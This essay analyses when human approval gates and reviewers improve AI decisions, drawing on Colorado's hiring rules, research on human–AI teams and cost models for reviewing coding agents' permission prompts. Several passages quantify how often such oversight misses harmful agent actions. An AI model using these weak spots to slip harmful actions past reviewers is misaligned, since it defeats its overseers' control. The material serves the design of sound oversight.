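Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted the rules for it on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* how the rules apply to hiring. If a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a candidate, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption only with evidence.

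In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the information, since a rejected candidate has no way of knowing what the manager read. It also fits the evidence on anchoring better than a rule that relies on managers to report whether the score influenced them, because people are poor judges of that.

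The table lists the kinds of evidence that Staney quotes from the rules and shows how a manager who rubber-stamps could still provide each one.

| Evidence that helps to rebut the presumption | How a rubber-stamping manager could still have it |
|---|---|
| She independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output | She read the file after seeing the score, and looked for support for it |
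| She had the time reasonably necessary | She had the time and used it for something else |
| She had the authority to conduct her own review | She never used it |
| She had expertise in the subject | She relied on the score anyway |
| The employer has made a decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output | She overruled the AI in an easy case, or at random |

A manager who could show all five would be more believable than one who could show only the last. The last is also the easiest to fake, and an employer that made it a target would reward managers for disagreeing with the AI, whether or not it was wrong.

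When the law covers the tool, the employer must also explain the tool's role to rejected candidates within 30 days, and they can ask for a person to review the decision. The employer then has 45 days to complete the review, and AI may not assist in it. Keeping AI out prevents a second recommendation from the same system, but knowing that the candidate has already been rejected may still anchor the reviewer.

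The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Enforcement is also on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in a court challenge to the law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, and proving that anyone discriminated would require a separate case.

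An employer that expects to need this evidence could collect something stronger than time logs. It could give some practice candidates in the queue scores that their work samples plainly contradict, and record how often its managers notice. A manager who catches most of the wrong scores and leaves most of the correct ones alone has shown that she reads the samples and that they can change her mind.

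## When does human review improve on the AI alone?

A hiring manager can read every work sample, prove to a regulator that she did, and still make worse choices than the AI would have made alone. Researchers compare decisions against two standards to tell whether an approval gate improves them.

The stricter standard for human review is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. If they don't, the employer is paying for reviews that don't make decisions more accurate. The looser standard is that they do at least as well as the person alone. This looser standard matters most where the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, because the main worry there is that the AI will mislead that person. In Agarwal and colleagues' true-or-false experiment, people who saw the AI's estimates met only the looser standard. They did better than people without the estimates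 but slightly worse than the AI alone.

### What experiments find on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations to combine studies that used different scales. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

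When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as at an approval gate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

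| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. The arithmetic also works against reviewing a strong AI. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. If every catch leads to the right answer and every false rejection to a wrong one, review raises accuracy only when

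p × c > (1 − p) × f.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the bad proposals. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she can reject up to 5.6% of its good proposals before she does more harm than good. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she can reject only about 0.5%.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results because most of the studies didn't measure the AI alone, so they can't show whether adding a person improved on it.

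The pattern is similar in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from human–AI teams, usually on short-term measures of a single task. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies found that teams did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

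These averages may understate what people could achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis had conditions where participants learned the right answers. Among studies with AI explanations, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 when people got this feedback, and to trail it by 0.31 when they didn't. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences could explain the gap. If feedback is the reason, the negative figure probably describes most approval gates better, since reviewers seldom hear whether they were right.

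People can also improve on an AI that outperforms them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. But they worked jointly with the AI, which lets a person contribute more than a reviewer who can only accept or refuse a finished answer.

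### Citations that a reviewer can check

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment, which usually means winning without a contest. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests in debt cases each year. Its staff lawyers have about four minutes per request to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

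Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted without AI assistance, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had such defects, and the court had refused none of those six.

The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement. It first retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and a language model picks out relevant quotations and tables. Software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" using only the remaining passages, and cites its evidence. The reviewer can open the page and see the cited passage highlighted.

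When the assistant cites its evidence, a reviewer can check an answer more quickly than she could find it herself. For example, if a creditor must sue within four years of the last payment, a reviewer without the assistant has to search the file for evidence of that date. With the assistant, she can read the quoted evidence, open the page and compare two dates. But the citation doesn't reveal evidence the assistant missed, such as a conflicting date on a page it never retrieved.

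In a controlled study, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The table shows how they handled three kinds of defect.

| Defect | Share of defects found, without / with the assistant | Share of valid cases wrongly rejected, without / with the assistant |
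|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment (11 cases) | 73% / 82% | 18% / 9% |
| Should reduce the amount (18 cases) | 61% / 94% | 7% / 9% |
| Creditor could fix it (44 cases) | 86% / 89% | 31% / 18% |

Students with the assistant found more real defects and raised fewer false alarms, both for defects that should prevent judgment and for fixable ones. This suggests that their d′ rose, since a shift in threshold alone would not do both. However, the numbers are small, and the gain from 73% to 82% is one extra case.

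Students using the assistant clearly did better than students alone, but the evidence that they did better than the assistant alone is weaker. Averaged over seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. The one-point advantage over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right.

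Court staff know the work better than these students but have less than half as much time, so they might check fewer citations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether the habit of checking lasts.

### Counting a refused paper as a success

Human approval gates appear to work very well in Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. The study compared two ways of having AI agents do social-science research with the same language model. In one, the model ran the whole process and wrote its own code. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Critical failures occurred in 72 of 100 runs without the fixed code and human approval, and in 16 of 100 runs with them.

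The researchers counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed paper. In one such run, the AI compared rural and urban people in China to estimate the effect of a health insurance scheme on inflammation. A statistical check showed that the two groups had been changing differently before the scheme began, which made the comparison invalid. Early drafts of the paper understated this problem, but the researcher reviewing it at the final gate refused to approve it.

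Calling this a success makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of circulation. But the measure ignores good papers that a gate wrongly refuses, so a gate that refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero.

The expert graders' other ratings show how much the counting rule matters. They judged the causal method not credible in 35 of the 100 runs with controls, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with this flaw therefore counted as successes, presumably because someone had stopped them. If only research that met all three of the graders' criteria counted as a success, the success rate would be 28% without controls and between 26% and 65% with them, depending on how much the flaws overlapped. The flaws overlapped almost completely in the runs without controls, so the rate with controls is probably near the top of its range. The controls probably improved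 the research as well as stopping bad papers, but the fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16% combines the two effects.

People were also only part of the difference. In 80 further runs, Zhu and colleagues tested the gates and the fixed code separately.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

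With fixed code in place, failures fell only from seven in 20 runs without the gates to four in 20 with them. That difference could easily be chance, and the gates also benefited from the counting rule. Fixed code seems to have contributed at least as much as the human gates.

### A monitor who can't see the error

Reviewers in the court study could look up the facts, but participants in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) had little to check an estimate against. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, and chose to receive an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. They knew the two sources were equally accurate on average.

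Participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points, but it also made the predictions slightly worse. The average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks (p = 0.04).

These monitors changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping in the usual sense, but they did not target the estimates that most needed changing. They adjusted 60% of those with large errors (at least 26 ranks) and 64% of the others. Their adjustments averaged 9.6 ranks when the error was large and 11.3 when it wasn't. If an adjustment counts as a rejection, their d′ was about −0.1, which means they showed no ability to tell good estimates from bad.

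Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary, describes this as a failure to act as an emergency brake. But it is hard to see how the monitors could have succeeded. A large error means a pupil did far better or worse than the model predicted from the profile, and the profile was all the monitors had. The result should concern employers whose reviewers see only the facts the algorithm has already used, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who can open a file and find the mistake.

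### When is a gate worth its cost?

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally serious and a reviewer's time as free. A gate is worth its cost if

p × c × L > t + (1 − p) × f × R.

Here L is the harm averted by catching one bad proposal, t is the resources spent on one review, and R is the loss from wrongly rejecting a good proposal. All three must be in the same unit, such as money or hours of work. The left side is the average harm each review prevents. The right side is the average resources spent on each review plus the average loss from any good work it blocks.

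A hypothetical company's coding agents produce 10,000 permission prompts, 10 of them harmful. Reading each prompt takes 10 seconds, and reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers. The company would spend about 28 hours on review to catch 1.4 harmful prompts, or about 20 hours per catch. If reviewers also refused 3% of the harmless prompts and each refusal wasted five minutes, the total would rise to about 39 hours per catch.

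Losing a customer database could easily be worse than losing 39 hours of work, so even this gate might be worth having. It would still be a poor safeguard, because it would let through between eight and nine of the ten harmful prompts.

The values of p and c should describe the proposals that remain after any other checks. If Anthropic's classifier screened the prompts first and performed as it did in the company's test, only about 1.1 harmful prompts would reach the reviewers, who would catch about 5% of them. If the reviewers still had to read nearly all the harmless prompts, they would need about 490 hours to catch one harmful prompt.

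A better AI lowers p, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so c may fall too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can therefore become more expensive. It also points out that better accuracy doesn't guarantee less harm. If AI tripled the number of applications sent to a review agency, and better screening halved the chance that each decision was wrong, the agency would make one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before.

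### Sending people only part of the work

The cost condition suggests improving a gate either by adding citations, which can make each review faster and more accurate, or by sending people fewer proposals, chosen so that a larger share are bad. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, although the studies also differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues' best design also divided the work, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about.

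*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for companies: set a target for how often the final decision must be right, find the cheapest review policy that meets it on one set of cases, and then test that policy on new cases. The paper's example is an audit of patient records, where an agent might have to determine whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and its confidence, and the policy determines which verdicts go to a clinician.

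GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in the clinicians' workload. The target was modest, since it allows nearly a quarter of final decisions to be wrong.

A person can also review only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and a statistical model used these ratings to predict the average score human reviewers gave. The researchers then measured how much adding human ratings for only some aspects improved the prediction.

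In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect is proportional to

β² × V.

V measures how much people's ratings vary in ways the AI's ratings can't predict, and β measures how strongly that variation affects the final score. Reviewing an aspect wastes a person's time if the AI already predicts it well or if it hardly affects the decision. Choosing the aspects where people and the AI seemed likely to disagree most worked less well, because some of those disagreements barely affected the score.

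With the AI's ratings alone, predictions were off by about 0.7 points on average. One well-chosen human rating brought the average error below 0.55. With the two GPT models, two or three human ratings predicted the score about as well as all ten. The most useful aspects for a human to rate were originality and the rigour of the evidence.

This may overstate the saving in human work. Tan and colleagues had an AI extract the ratings from complete reviews by people who were supposed to have read the whole paper, rather than asking people to rate only two or three aspects. Someone asked only about rigour might still have to read most of the paper. The reviewers' overall opinion may also have influenced what they wrote about each aspect, which would make a few ratings look more informative than they would be if collected separately.

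### What reviewers do when nobody tells them where to look

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people with grading experience. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and one complained that "you still had to read everything".

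Regrading lets the reviewer form her own judgement, but it takes at least as long as grading without the AI, which removes most of the reason for using one. On reflection, the participants preferred to focus on answers such as those with full or zero marks, those where the AI was unsure, and borderline cases where a mistake could make a student fail. Some also suggested starting with the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which would be good for morale but might leave the hardest errors uncorrected.

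In a study by Faas and colleagues, two of the four groups designed a screen without an "accept" button for each answer, because they thought the button encouraged people to regrade everything. A reviewer would change the marks she disagreed with and then finish the task. This could save effort, but an unchanged mark would no longer show whether she had looked at it. The study collected ideas and didn't test whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

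### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Any system that chooses cases for review, often called a router, limits how many bad proposals reviewers can catch. If it sends them 70% of the bad proposals and they catch 60% of those, they catch 42% of all bad proposals. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 70%.

A router can still help reviewers catch more harmful prompts in less time than reading everything. Suppose the hypothetical company sends reviewers only 500 of its 10,000 prompts, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewers spend a minute on each and catch 60% of the harmful prompts they see. On average, they catch 4.8 harmful prompts in about 8 hours, compared with 1.4 in 28 hours under the original gate. At the same 60% rate, they would catch more than under the original gate even if the router sent them only three of the ten harmful prompts.

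Routing can prevent less harm than reading everything if some harms are much worse than others. Suppose one harmful prompt would do 100 times as much damage as each of the other nine, and the router misses it. If each ordinary harm counts as 1 unit, the routed gate prevents an average of 4.8 units. Reading everything prevents an average of about 15, because reviewers then have a 13.6% chance of stopping the worst prompt. Routing would therefore prevent about two-thirds less harm, even though it would catch more than three times as many harmful prompts.

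This is a realistic danger when the router relies on the agent's own confidence, which can be high even for a disastrous command. An average accuracy target wouldn't reveal the problem. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe losses, and a company could also send every irreversible action to a person, however confident the agent is.

Randomly checking skipped prompts helps with common errors but not with very rare ones. A sample of 500 from the 9,500 skipped prompts would have about a 5% chance of including the worst one. The company could learn more by adding dangerous test commands to the router's input and counting how many reach a reviewer.
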